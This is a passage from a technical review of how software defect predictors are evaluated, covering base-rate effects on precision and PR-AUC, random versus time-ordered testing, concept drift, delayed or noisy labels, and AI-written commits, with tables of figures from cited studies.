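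Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to class imbalance, and they consider ROC AUC less suitable for such imbalanced data. It is useful here, though, because it does not depend on the base rate. Under pure label shift, the ROC AUC of the original models would have stayed at 0.853, but it fell to 0.681, so something else changed too. The original models had learned to distinguish commits that introduce vulnerabilities from commits that fix them, and their training data contained no neutral commits. Fixes make up all the safe commits in the restricted test but only about 1% of those in the full one.

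A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If a model's scores follow a normal curve of the same width in each class, a ROC AUC of 0.853 implies a PR-AUC of 0.77 at the restricted test's base rate, close to the actual 0.805, and 0.07 at the full test's base rate. On this assumption, the lower base rate accounts for most of the fall, and the unfamiliar negatives account for the rest, from 0.07 to 0.017. Correcting the restricted test for the base rate alone would still have overestimated the PR-AUC about fourfold.

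The models' ranking also changed. In the restricted Linux test, a combined model called SimCom came first with a PR-AUC of 0.892, and a logistic regression on 14 features came sixth of seven with 0.788. When the same trained models were tested on all commits, the logistic regression came first with 0.024, and SimCom scored 0.014.

The researchers then tried five common remedies for imbalance, such as deleting safe commits from the training data until the classes were equal. The gains were mostly small and inconsistent. The best Linux average was 0.062. Rebalancing the training data can help a model learn, but it doesn't change the test set's base rate, so even a well-trained model is still tested on mostly safe commits.

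### Precision at a stated base rate

If precision changes from one period to the next, a team will want to know whether the model got worse or defects merely became rarer. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, had this problem with a fraud detection system whose PR-AUC fell over time while fraud also became rarer. Their solution is to calculate precision as if the base rate had a fixed reference value, π₀:

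calibrated precision = TP / (TP + k·FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. ("Calibrated" here describes the metric and is unrelated to probability calibration.) The result is the same as putting the model's TPR and FPR into the precision formula with π₀ in place of π. Calibrated versions of F1 and PR-AUC are derived from it.

If the reference rate is 20% and the actual rate in a given month is 5%, k is 0.21. The model in the first table raises 40 true and 95 false alarms per 1,000 changes. Weighted by k, the 95 false alarms count as 20, so calibrated precision is 0.67, the same as at a base rate of 20%. If the model had raised 120 false alarms, calibrated precision would be 0.61, and the team would know that the rarity of defects did not explain the whole decline in precision.

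Siblini and colleagues suggest using the historical average as the reference rate for monitoring, and the lowest expected rate for planning a deployment. They advise against choosing 50% out of habit. On four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, metrics calibrated to 50% produced model rankings closer to those from ROC AUC than to those from the original precision-based metrics, because false alarms counted for much less at that rate.

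Brabec and colleagues use the same formula and recommend plotting precision over a range of base rates. They argue against the common practice of discarding test examples until the test set has the desired base rate. As a demonstration, they used a neural network to find pictures of agama lizards, which made up 0.1% of an image collection. They estimated performance at a base rate of 1% in two ways, first by keeping all the images and applying the formula, then by deleting negatives at random. Repeating the random deletion 30 times gave noticeably different precision-recall curves, even though 5,000 images remained each time.

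The formula requires a good estimate of the FPR, which is hard to get when the FPR is small. At an FPR of 0.001, a test with 10,000 negatives yields about ten false alarms, and a few more or fewer would change the estimated precision considerably. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any base rate, the uncertainty in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in TPR and FPR. If both are known to within 10%, precision is known to within 0.10.

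Researchers have begun to use such metrics elsewhere. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), on controlling language models, uses an F1 score calibrated to a stated base rate. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news data set, recommends F1 at a matched base rate whenever two test procedures have different shares of fake articles. Otherwise, readers may mistake a poorly placed threshold for a decline in the model's ability to tell the classes apart. The model selected in the audit had a ROC AUC of 0.987 on unfamiliar topics but an F1 of 0.807.

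All of this relies on TPR and FPR staying the same when the base rate changes. Baygin and colleagues caution that these rates rarely stay the same in real data, and the Linux study is a clear example. Using a reference base rate to make two periods comparable also requires the actual base rate of each period, which an evaluator has to estimate first where labels are missing.

### The cost of false alarms

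Reporting ROC AUC avoids shifts in the score caused by a changed base rate, because the metric does not depend on the base rate. For the same reason, it does not measure what fraction of a model's alarms are false.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the example of a small computer network that logs a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records, the figure is 58%, so the detection rate makes little difference. If it catches them all but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, though its ROC AUC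 is at least 0.999. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, but the same calculation applies to any similarly rare event.

This is why Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots for data with a rare class. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the general rule that PR-AUC is better in such cases. It shows that both metrics average the false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the positive examples. ROC AUC gives all these thresholds equal weight, whereas PR-AUC divides each false positive rate by the share of examples that the model flags at that threshold. PR-AUC therefore favours improvements near the top of the ranking. This suits a team that can inspect only the few riskiest changes, but not a screening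 programme that has to catch low-scoring cases, however rare the disease. PR-AUC can also favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common, at the expense of other groups.

Their argument concerns the choice between models on one data set. For comparisons across time, PR-AUC still needs its base rate stated, and ROC AUC still says nothing about the number of false alarms per real one. Neither contains the actual costs of errors, which a team can include directly. Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost, calculated with the base rate of the setting where the model will work. For two classes, with correct decisions costing nothing, it is

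expected cost = π·(1 − TPR)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − π)·FPR·(cost of a false alarm)

At a base rate of 5%, the cautious model had a much better F1 than the model in the first table, 0.61 against 0.43. If a missed defect costs five times as much as a false alarm, the cautious model is also cheaper. If it costs twenty times as much, the other model is cheaper despite its lower F1, because it misses half as many defects. The two models cost the same when a missed defect costs 7.6 times as much as a false alarm.

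## Do defect predictors score differently when time order is respected?

Usually they do, and most often they score lower. The size of the drop varies widely, and for some projects and models the score rises instead.

In *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (2015), Tan, Tan and colleagues compared random cross-validation with a time-ordered test on six open-source projects and one project at the networking company Cisco. They used the same decision-tree method for both. For cross-validation, they shuffled each project's code changes into ten folds. For the time-ordered test, they trained on past changes, left a gap so that late bug reports could come in, and tested on a later period. They repeated the time-ordered test three to ten times per project, adding newer data each time.

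| Project | Precision, random folds | Precision, time order | Recall, random folds | Recall, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

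Random folds gave higher precision than testing in time order on every project, by 18.4 percentage points on average, and higher F1, by 26.6 points. At Cisco, more than half of the alarms were correct with random folds, but fewer than one in five were correct in time order. Fewer than 14% of the Cisco changes were defective, so flagging changes at random would have given a precision below 14%.

On the open-source projects, recall mostly fell even further than precision. The Linux model found about half of the defective changes under random folds and 4% in time order. Readers who see only precision can miss such a drop. When the researchers rebalanced the Linux training data, precision in time order was 73.7%, higher than under random folds, but recall was 0.9%. The researchers also tried many settings and reported the most precise one for each project, so the 73.7% is partly luck even though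 the test respected time order.

### What random folds give the model

Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to random folds, which let a model train on changes made after the one it is scoring and on labels that nobody knew at the time. Suppose a developer commits change 5, which contains a bug, then change 6, and fixes the bug in change 7. When the developer commits change 6, the team's records still show change 5 as clean. Random cross-validation labels every change using what was discovered later, so the model that scores change 6 has already learned that change 5 was defective.

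The design probably also widened the gap. On the open-source projects, ten-fold cross-validation trained on roughly 8,000 to 12,000 changes at a time, while the time-ordered training sets averaged 1,100 to 1,800. Part of the drop may therefore come from the smaller training sets. A team with a long project history could have trained on more changes, so the time-ordered scores may be somewhat too low.

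The examples were also not independent. Tan and colleagues treat the edits to each file in a commit as a separate change, and their features include words from the commit message. A commit that touches five files yields five examples with the same message, and a shuffle into ten folds will almost always put them in more than one fold. The model can then match a test example to training examples from the same commit, much as the nearest-neighbour model did in Li's simulation. The 18.4 points therefore combine the effects of drift, hindsight, dependence and training-set size, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

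### ROC AUC can move either way

Falessi and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data* (2018). They used ten classifiers on 15 projects to predict which modules of a release were defective, and compared the ROC AUC from ten-fold cross-validation with that from walk-forward evaluation. The differences ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, both large for ROC AUC, and neither procedure consistently gave higher scores.

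The difference was statistically significant in 45 of the 150 combinations of project and classifier, or 30%. (The abstract gives 45%, apparently confusing the count with the percentage.) Even 30% is too high for practical purposes, because 15 of the 45 involve ZeroR, a dummy classifier that ignores the features and gives every module the same score. Its true ROC AUC is therefore 0.5 under any split of the data, and a significant difference is presumably an artefact of the calculation. Without ZeroR, the difference was significant in 30 of 135 combinations, or 22%.

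If the tests used the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 135, so some of the differences are very likely real. The procedures may still differ in the other 105 combinations, because a project with only a few releases provides few walk-forward tests, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

### Did changing defect rates cause the differences?

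*On the Need of Preserving Order of Data* also reports the share of defective modules in each project's earlier and later releases. The share fell from 27% to 7% in JEdit and rose from 29% to 92% in Log4J, and it changed substantially in most other projects. The average relative change, ignoring direction, was 82%.

Comparing halves hides some of the movement. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, list the share for each release of 14 open-source Java projects. Six of them show how irregular the changes are:

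| Project | Defective modules in successive releases |
|---|---|
| Xerces | 48%, 16%, 15%, 74% |
| Xalan | 15%, 48%, 46%, 99% |
| Log4J | 25%, 34%, 92% |
| Velocity | 75%, 66%, 34% |
| Ant | 16%, 22%, 11%, 26%, 22% |
| Camel | 4%, 36%, 17%, 19% |

Changes in the share of modules labelled defective may not be due entirely to changes in code quality. In the last Xalan release, 898 of 909 modules are labelled defective. The labels depend on bug fixes found by searching commit messages for set patterns, so a change in how developers worded their messages could also have changed the labels.

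The table of base rates shows that the rates changed, but not that these changes explain the gaps between cross-validation and walk-forward evaluation. Under pure label shift, an unchanged model would keep the same ROC AUC. Training at a different base rate should not matter much either, because multiplying every module's odds of a defect by the same factor doesn't change the best possible ranking. A low base rate can still harm performance indirectly by leaving the model few defective examples to learn from.

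Lucene and Xalan also show the opposite of what one would expect if changes in the defect rate drove the score differences, although two projects cannot settle the matter. Lucene's defect rate barely changed between the halves, but three real classifiers had significantly different scores under the two procedures. For Xalan, whose defect rate rose by 124%, only one real classifier's scores differed significantly. A change in what defective and clean modules look like, or in how features relate to defects, could affect ROC AUC directly.

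A better test would equalise the defect rates and check whether the gap disappeared. Bangash and colleagues did something close to this by deleting examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size, then repeating one of their time-ordered evaluations and the version that ignored dates. The results still differed significantly for all five methods they studied. This suggests that defect rates don't explain the whole gap, although the deletions also left much less data.

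### Do the same methods stay on top?

Researchers often use evaluations to choose between methods. Bias doesn't affect that choice if it inflates every method's score equally. Bangash and colleagues examined whether this holds for five methods of cross-project prediction, in which a model learns from other projects because the target project has no suitable labels of its own. The methods all used decision trees and differed mainly in how they adapted the other projects' data.

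The researchers sorted the releases into half-year periods and chose a date to divide past from future. They trained on either the last few periods before that date or the whole past, and tested on either the next few periods or the whole future, which gave four combinations. They skipped one period after the dividing date to give bugs time to surface, and repeated this for every possible date and window length. A project in the training set never appeared in the test set. For comparison, they also ran an evaluation that ignored dates.

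| Method | F1, dates ignored | F1, time order | ROC AUC, dates ignored | ROC AUC, time order | Rank, dates ignored | Ranks in the four time-ordered designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam15 | 0.492 | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.637 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Ma12 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.581 | 0.577 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Amasaki15 | 0.388 | 0.368 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 3 | 3, 2, 4, 3 |
| CamargoCruz09 | 0.389 | 0.345 | 0.468 | 0.553 | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
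| Watanabe08 | 0.392 | 0.373 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 5 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |

(The ranks combine four metrics, including two not in the table.)

On average, respecting time order lowered F1 by 0.005 to 0.044. The differences were statistically significant in at least two metrics for every method, but the effect sizes were small or negligible. For CamargoCruz09, ROC AUC rose from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing.

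These gaps are far smaller than those Tan and colleagues found, possibly because of the cross-project design. Even when the evaluation ignored dates, the model was never trained on another release of the project it was tested on. Its training data could include later releases of other projects, but not near-copies of the test modules or information about the project's future defect rate. This suggests that much of the advantage from random splits comes from information about the project itself. The studies also differ in their data sets and units of prediction, so the comparison is only suggestive.

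Nam15 came first in every design, with a large lead of more than 0.1 in F1. It labels modules by how many of their metrics exceed the median, so it probably depends less than the others on old defect labels. The ranks of the other methods were much less stable, with a standard deviation of about one place across dividing dates. Watanabe08, for example, came last when the researchers ignored dates but second in two of the time-ordered designs. The other methods' average F1 scores were within 0.03 of each other, so small changes in the data could reorder them. An evaluator with results from a single period can put some trust in a large lead but little in a narrow one.

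Scores also varied widely around these averages from one date to another. In one design, Nam15's F1 was above 0.8 at one dividing date and about 0.35 at the next, half a year later. Within the four designs, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.05 to 0.09, and that of ROC AUC was at most 0.046. A larger spread in F1 is roughly what one would expect, because the defect rate of the test releases ranged from 4% to 99% and only F1 depends on it. After the researchers equalised the classes, the standard deviations rose to at least 0.11 for F1 and 0.08 for ROC AUC. Smaller samples may explain the rise, because deleting examples makes any score noisier.

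Time is not the only possible cause of the variation. The mix of projects changes from one half-year to the next. F1 also varied even more in the evaluation that ignored dates, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18. Bangash and colleagues acknowledge they cannot say whether time is the main factor. Some of their dates are also doubtful. Four releases of the document library POI have the same date in June 2007, and three releases of Camel have the same date in January 2009, which suggests that these are not the original release dates.

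### Frozen models and updated ones

An evaluation can respect time order in more than one way, and the choice affects the score. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, September 2026) compared three protocols on 78,206 commits from 11 Apache Software Foundation projects. The random protocol ignores dates. In the block-based protocol, a model trains on earlier commits and then scores a long block of later ones without being updated. In the online protocol, the model scores commits one at a time, receives each label 50 commits later, and is refitted every 200 commits.

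They tested three established models this way. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, used 12 properties of each commit, while LApredict used only the number of added lines. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for defective and clean commits.

| Model | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, block | Macro-F1, online | ROC AUC, random | ROC AUC, block | ROC AUC, online |
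|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.754 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.720 | 0.583 | 0.636 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
| LApredict | 0.667 | 0.596 | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

Random splits gave the highest Macro-F1 for all three models. Gradient boosting scored 0.084 higher under random splits than under the online protocol, and 0.137 higher than under the block-based protocol. The gap between random splits and the online protocol was smallest for LApredict, at 0.030, perhaps because a model with a single feature can hardly memorise the details of neighbouring commits. The choice of protocol also changed the order of the models. Gradient boosting led LApredict by 0.053 under random splits, trailed it by 0.013 under the block-based protocol, and was level with it under the online protocol.

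Hesamolhokama and colleagues argue that the block-based protocol underestimates performance, because a deployed model could keep learning. For example, suppose a model's error rate grows by one percentage point for every 1,000 commits since its training data ended. If the model stays frozen while it scores 5,000 commits, it is on average 2,500 commits out of date, which adds 2.5 points to its measured error. If the team retrains it every 200 commits and each label arrives 50 commits late, the model is only 50 to 250 commits out of date, which adds 0.15 points on average. The frozen model's score is therefore too low for a team that retrains regularly, but correct for one that leaves its model unchanged for 5,000 commits.

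But retraining may not explain the whole difference. In the online protocol, the researchers also adjusted the classification threshold every 150 commits after the first 300, to maximise Macro-F1 on past commits. Their own model's final thresholds ranged from 0.25 on Hive, where 62% of commits are defective, to 0.75 on Flink, where 25% are. If the frozen models kept one threshold throughout, some of the online advantage in Macro-F1 comes from better thresholds. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by only 0.010 and 0.021 for the two larger models.

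LApredict is a logistic regression on one feature, the number of added lines. As long as it treats more added lines as riskier, it ranks commits by that number whatever its coefficients are, so refitting does not change how it ranks a given group of commits. Yet its ROC AUC was 0.775 in the block-based protocol and 0.750 online. The protocols probably tested different commits, since the online one starts after 5% of a project's history and the block-based one needs a long training period. Pooling scores from successive versions of the model could also lower the online figure, because the same number of added lines gets a different score after each refit.

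The online protocol is demanding because it starts early. In Zookeeper, the smallest project, 5% of the history is about 42 commits. The protocol is lenient about label delay, because 50 commits take only about ten days at Camel's average pace and many bugs take far longer to surface. The online figures are thus estimates for one updating routine and one label delay, and a team with different ones would need its own estimates.

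### Why the direction varies

The comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Random folds tend to raise a model's score by giving it advantages that it will not have in use. But the time-ordered score also depends on the test period, which can be easier or harder to predict than the project's history as a whole. If it is easier, the time-ordered score may be higher than the random-fold score, even without those advantages.

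A rule that flags every module shows this, because it learns nothing and so cannot benefit from training on future data. Its F1 depends only on the base rate. Across the releases that Bangash and colleagues list, 58% of Log4J modules and 57% of Velocity modules are defective, so the rule's F1 under random folds is about 0.73 in both projects. Tested on the last release alone, the rule scores 0.96 in Log4J, where the defect rate rose to 92%, and 0.51 in Velocity, where the rate fell to 34%. An evaluator would find random folds too pessimistic for Log4J and too optimistic for Velocity, although the rule is equally uninformative in both.

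Metrics that don't depend on the base rate remove this effect, but defects in a later release can also be easier or harder to tell from clean code. That may be why Falessi and colleagues found differences in ROC AUC in both directions. Averages over many projects are steadier because easy and hard periods partly cancel out, while the advantages of random folds remain. In the 2026 comparison, average ROC AUC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher under random splits than under online evaluation.

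For a model that scores new commits in the same project it learned from, a result from random folds is therefore probably too high, particularly if it is a precision or F1 score. Subtracting a standard amount would not correct it, because the excess varies between projects. In the seven projects that Tan and colleagues studied, the excess in precision ranged from 7.6 percentage points for PostgreSQL to 37.0 for Cisco. An evaluator who had only the random-fold scores, 65.0% for PostgreSQL and 55.5% for Cisco, could not have told which was more inflated.

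## Does the relation between code changes and defects itself change?

Concept drift is only one of several causes of the gap between random and time-ordered scores. Accuracy can also fall because the base rate of defects changed, because developers started making kinds of change that the model had rarely seen, or because the project began to record its bugs differently. Papers on defect prediction still often treat falling accuracy as direct evidence of concept drift, as *IRJIT* does for a model trained on the first 10% of a project's data. A study supports concept drift only to the extent that its design rules out the other causes.

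### Ageing models in Qt and OpenStack

The best-known evidence comes from McIntosh and Kamei, who studied a little under three years of code changes in Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and a little over two years in OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, both starting in 2011. They divided each history into three-month periods and, separately, into six-month periods. For each period, they fitted a short-period model on that period's changes alone and a long-period model on all changes so far, then tested both on every later period. The models were logistic regressions that could fit curves as well as straight lines. They used six families of features: the size of a change, its spread across files, the history of those files, the author's experience, the reviewers' experience, and the course of the code review.

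ROC AUC and the Brier score both worsened considerably within a year of training. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2020) reports that, for OpenStack, models trained on a single three-month period lost between 0.03 and 0.34 of ROC AUC after a year. In the same models, size accounted for between 3% and 37% of explanatory power, depending on the period, and review for between 2% and 59%. McIntosh and Kamei recommended retraining on data from the last three months. For deciding how to improve a project's quality, they recommended models built on at least six months of data, because feature importance fluctuates less in these models.

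### Some of the drift came from the labels

The SZZ algorithm attributes every bug to an earlier code change, even though some bugs have no such cause. For example, working code can fail because an external library changes its interface. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues call these extrinsic bugs. To count them in the OpenStack data, two raters classified the 1,880 issues behind the original labels. They found 212 extrinsic bugs (11%) and 548 issues (29%) that did not report a bug in the product, such as requests for new features.

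The researchers then removed the labels that came from extrinsic bugs, kept the other 548 issues, and repeated the original analysis. The models still lost accuracy with age, but the loss after a year now ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. The share of explanatory power from review varied between 6% and 26%, a much narrower range than before, while the share from size rose to between 20% and 49%. Much of the apparent change in how review relates to defects had therefore come from bugs that no recorded code change had caused.

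### How much of the loss is due to age?

Even the smaller range overstates the effect of age, because it compares a model's score on later data with its score on the period it was trained on. Models usually score higher on their training data, even without drift. For the five short-period models that the researchers could test a year later, the average drop in score was 0.14, but 0.10 of that had already appeared in the first quarter after training.

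A fairer comparison tests an older and a newer model on the same quarter, so that both face the same changes, labels and base rate. The scores that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues published allow this:

| Test quarter | ROC AUC, trained one quarter earlier | ROC AUC, trained a year earlier | Brier score, trained one quarter earlier | Brier score, trained a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
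| 6 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The older models have a lower ROC AUC in every comparison, by 0.05 on average. Most of that gap comes from the models trained on the project's first two quarters. For the other three, the difference is 0.02. The relation between changes and defects may have shifted as the project matured and then stabilised, or the first two models may have had too few defective changes to learn from.

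The Brier scores suggest a low base rate in those early quarters. A model that gave every change a probability equal to the base rate π would have a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.07 at a base rate of 8% and 0.19 at 25%. On their own training quarters, the OpenStack models scored 0.06 and 0.07 at the start but 0.16 by the seventh and eighth quarters, so the share of changes labelled defective probably rose substantially. A worsening Brier score is also poor evidence of drift in calibration, because the score gets worse as the base rate rises towards 50%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

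### No ageing in four other projects

In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) first repeated the original analysis on Qt and OpenStack and got the same results. They then applied its design to four projects from Kamei and colleagues' data: Mozilla, PostgreSQL, and two parts of the programming tool Eclipse. They divided the projects' histories, which run for six to fourteen years, into half-year periods. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and balanced the two classes in the training data.

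In these projects, the age of a model made no clear difference. Scores depended much more on the test period than on the training period. Logistic regression led to the same conclusion, so the choice of learning method does not explain the disagreement with the original study. Models trained on all past data had an average ROC AUC 0.01 to 0.02 higher than models trained on only the latest half-year, whereas on Qt and OpenStack recent data worked better.

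Jahanshahi and colleagues note that their four projects were not evolving rapidly, while McIntosh and Kamei had chosen two that were. That fits the OpenStack table, where models trained after the first half-year aged slowly. Any concept drift here seems limited to certain projects and phases, so an evaluator cannot assume that models decay at a standard rate.

The importance of the feature families did fluctuate in the four projects, as the original study found. A model's accuracy can stay the same while the features it relies on vary, because the families overlap. A change that adds many lines often touches many files, so a model can rely on size in one period and on spread in the next and make nearly the same predictions. Importance also depends on the inputs. If almost all changes in one quarter are of similar length, size will explain little in that quarter, even if a long change is as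 risky as ever. Estimates from a single quarter are also noisy. In the OpenStack replication, the contribution of review was statistically significant in only six of the nine three-month models. Fluctuating importance is therefore weak evidence that P(y|x) changed. It should concern a team that uses the model to decide what to improve, such as its review process, more than a team that only uses the risk scores.

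### Stable and unstable periods

In an earlier study, *Time variance and defect prediction in software projects*, Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues (2011) found both stability and change within the same projects. They predicted which of 51,992 files in Eclipse, NetBeans, Mozilla and OpenOffice would have bugs in a given month. For each target month, they trained models on many different past periods, from two months to the whole available history. They also tested each model on every later month. ROC AUC stayed high in some periods and varied widely in others.

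The researchers then looked for project features that accompanied the declines. Accuracy tended to fall when more authors were editing the project and when bug fixes made up more of the work. Both are plausible signs of concept drift, but they have other explanations. New authors bring new kinds of change, which shifts the inputs. The labels came from fixes that developers had linked to bug reports, so a burst of fixing could change which files are labelled buggy.

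### Two rules that stopped working

*Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral and Minku, 2022) looked for concept drift more directly, by following individual rules inside a model. The models were sets of decision trees that kept learning as labels arrived. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "if the author has little experience and the change touches several directories, predict a defect". Each rule covers one region of the feature space, so following it can show whether similar changes carry the same risk at different times.

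One rule was traced in Camel, a tool for connecting software systems, and another in the web server Tomcat. Each rule failed in a period after updates to it had stopped.

| Project | Defective share of the rule's training examples | Defective share of matching changes in the later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 47 of 119 (39%) | 33 of 200 (17%) |
| Tomcat | 117 of 120 (98%) | 16 of 111 (14%) |

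Cabral and Minku consider this strong evidence that P(y|x) changed, but acknowledge that nobody can prove such a change in real data because the true distribution is unknown. The Camel result is the more convincing of the two. The odds of a defect among matching changes fell to 0.3 times their earlier value. A change in the base rate alone could explain this only if the odds of a defect in the whole project had fallen just as far, for example if the base rate had dropped from 20% to 7%.

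The Tomcat figures are more dramatic but less reliable. In this setup, a change enters the training data as clean once a fixed waiting time has passed without a bug, and as defective whenever a bug surfaces. For more than five years, only one new change matched the Tomcat rule, yet over a hundred defective training examples did. Nearly all of these must have come from old commits whose bugs had only just surfaced. Many clean commits of the same kind had probably finished their waiting time before the rule existed, so they were never counted. If so, the true defect rate among those old changes was well below 98%.

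The two rules also show that accuracy doesn't always fall when the relation changes. Soon after the Camel rule was created, it was wrong on three of the five new changes that matched it, but five changes hardly affected the overall score. Accuracy fell later, when hundreds of matching changes arrived. An evaluator who dated the concept drift by the drop in accuracy could be years late, because the drop also depends on the mix of inputs.

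Cabral and Minku found that existing online methods gave unstable results across ten projects. Their own method, which adjusts how often the model trains on each class based on its recent predictions, was significantly more stable in all ten without losing average performance. This suggests that something in the data drifts, but the adjustment could help even if only the base rate of defects changed.

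### When the error rate is the evidence

Kabir, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Version Software Defect Prediction Considering Concept Drift and Chronological Splitting*, tested for drift in 30 versions of seven projects. Their procedure uses a chi-square test to compare a model's errors between versions, and reports drift if the difference is large enough. They found that rising error rates were associated with drift, and that the procedure detected drift better when the model was trained on a recent window than on all past versions.

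This procedure cannot distinguish concept drift from a change in the base rate, and the base rates in these data vary widely. In one project, the share of faulty modules was 8%, 36% and 6% in three successive versions. The cautious model from the earlier example flags 60% of defective cases and 2% of clean ones. If those two rates stayed the same, its error rate in the three versions would be 5%, 16% and 4%. With more than 3,500 modules in each version, a chi-square test would easily detect the difference and indicate concept drift, even though the model worked equally well on each class in all three versions.

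*Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* analyses ten projects using principal curves, which are smooth lines through the middle of a cloud of data points, and finds shifts that the class balance does not explain. However, a principal curve can move because developers make different kinds of code changes, so its movement does not establish that the same kind of change became more or less risky.

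### Telling the causes apart

No single comparison isolates concept drift, but different designs remove different rivals:

| Rival explanation | A design that removes it | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate changed | Use ROC AUC | McIntosh and Kamei, both replications, Ekanayake and colleagues |
| The test period was harder | Test old and new models on the same period | The same four studies |
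| Bug recording changed | Check labels by hand, with the same rules for all periods | Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, for extrinsic bugs |
| New kinds of input arrived | Compare the defect rates of similar changes at different times | Cabral and Minku, for two rules |

The first two designs do not rule out new inputs as an explanation. An old model may rank today's changes badly because its training data contained nothing like them, even if such changes would have been just as risky in the past. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) suggests one way to investigate this. It tests several shifts separately, for example by dividing programs by developer in one test and by date in another. If a defect model did as badly on changes by unfamiliar developers from its training period as on changes from a later period, a change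 of staff might be enough to explain its decline.

Comparing the defect rates of similar changes across years comes closest to testing whether P(y|x) has changed. Suppose 10% of small changes and 40% of large ones were defective last year. If the rates are now 5% and 25%, the odds of a defect have roughly halved for both groups, as they would under label shift. If the rates are now 10% and 15%, only large changes have become safer, which a change in the base rate alone cannot explain. This comparison needs many labels. With 100 large changes a year, the 95% margin of error on a 40% defect rate is about 10 percentage points either way. It also needs labels of equal quality from both years, including equal time for bugs to surface.

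### Projects where AI writes the code

Coding agents may change the inputs, the labels and the relation between them at the same time. Two studies describe changes in the inputs, P(x). *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined commits from 2022 to 2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found that AI wrote a substantial part of the new code, mostly tests, documentation, refactoring and code that connects other components. People still wrote most of the core logic. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code probably written by AI resembled human code in its structure but had more comments and less reuse across files.

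The labels could drift because many labelling tools recognise a bug fix by words in the commit message. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 55% of commits by the agent Claude Code contained such words, 1.32 times the human rate in the same projects. Agents may fix more bugs, but their messages are also longer, which makes them more likely to include a word like "fix". *Agent or Human?* (2026) puts the typical Claude Code message at 73 words, against 10 for a human one. Human messages have grown longer too, so the labels on human commits could also drift.

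*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI code was shorter and simpler than human code but contained more vulnerabilities, in both Python and Java. A model that had learned from human code that short, simple code is safe would underestimate the risk in AI code. For defects in general, AI produced fewer defective samples than people did in Python but many more in Java. The comparison used models from 2025 or earlier. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* offers some evidence that AI code is less prone to bugs. Commits by three agents came immediately before a human bug fix to the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict. This measure is rough because the commit before a fix often did not cause the bug, and the comparison does not account for the size or purpose of commits.

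All of these studies compare code or commits by author. To test for concept drift, a researcher would also have to check whether a defect model trained before the agents arrived misjudges later commits with the same features. The researcher would need to know who wrote each commit to rule out a mere change in the mix of authors, but authorship is hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Agent or Human?* reports that after explicit signatures were removed from commits, one of its detectors separated Claude Code or Copilot commits from human ones with a ROC AUC of only about 0.70 in unfamiliar repositories.

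## What happens when labels arrive late?

A code change counts as clean until someone finds a bug, fixes it and traces it back to the change. Some changes with a clean label are therefore defective changes whose bugs nobody has found yet, and recent changes include the most of them. Verification latency is the delay between a prediction and the arrival of its true label. Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured it in ten open-source projects and found delays from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. Five of the projects show how much it varies:

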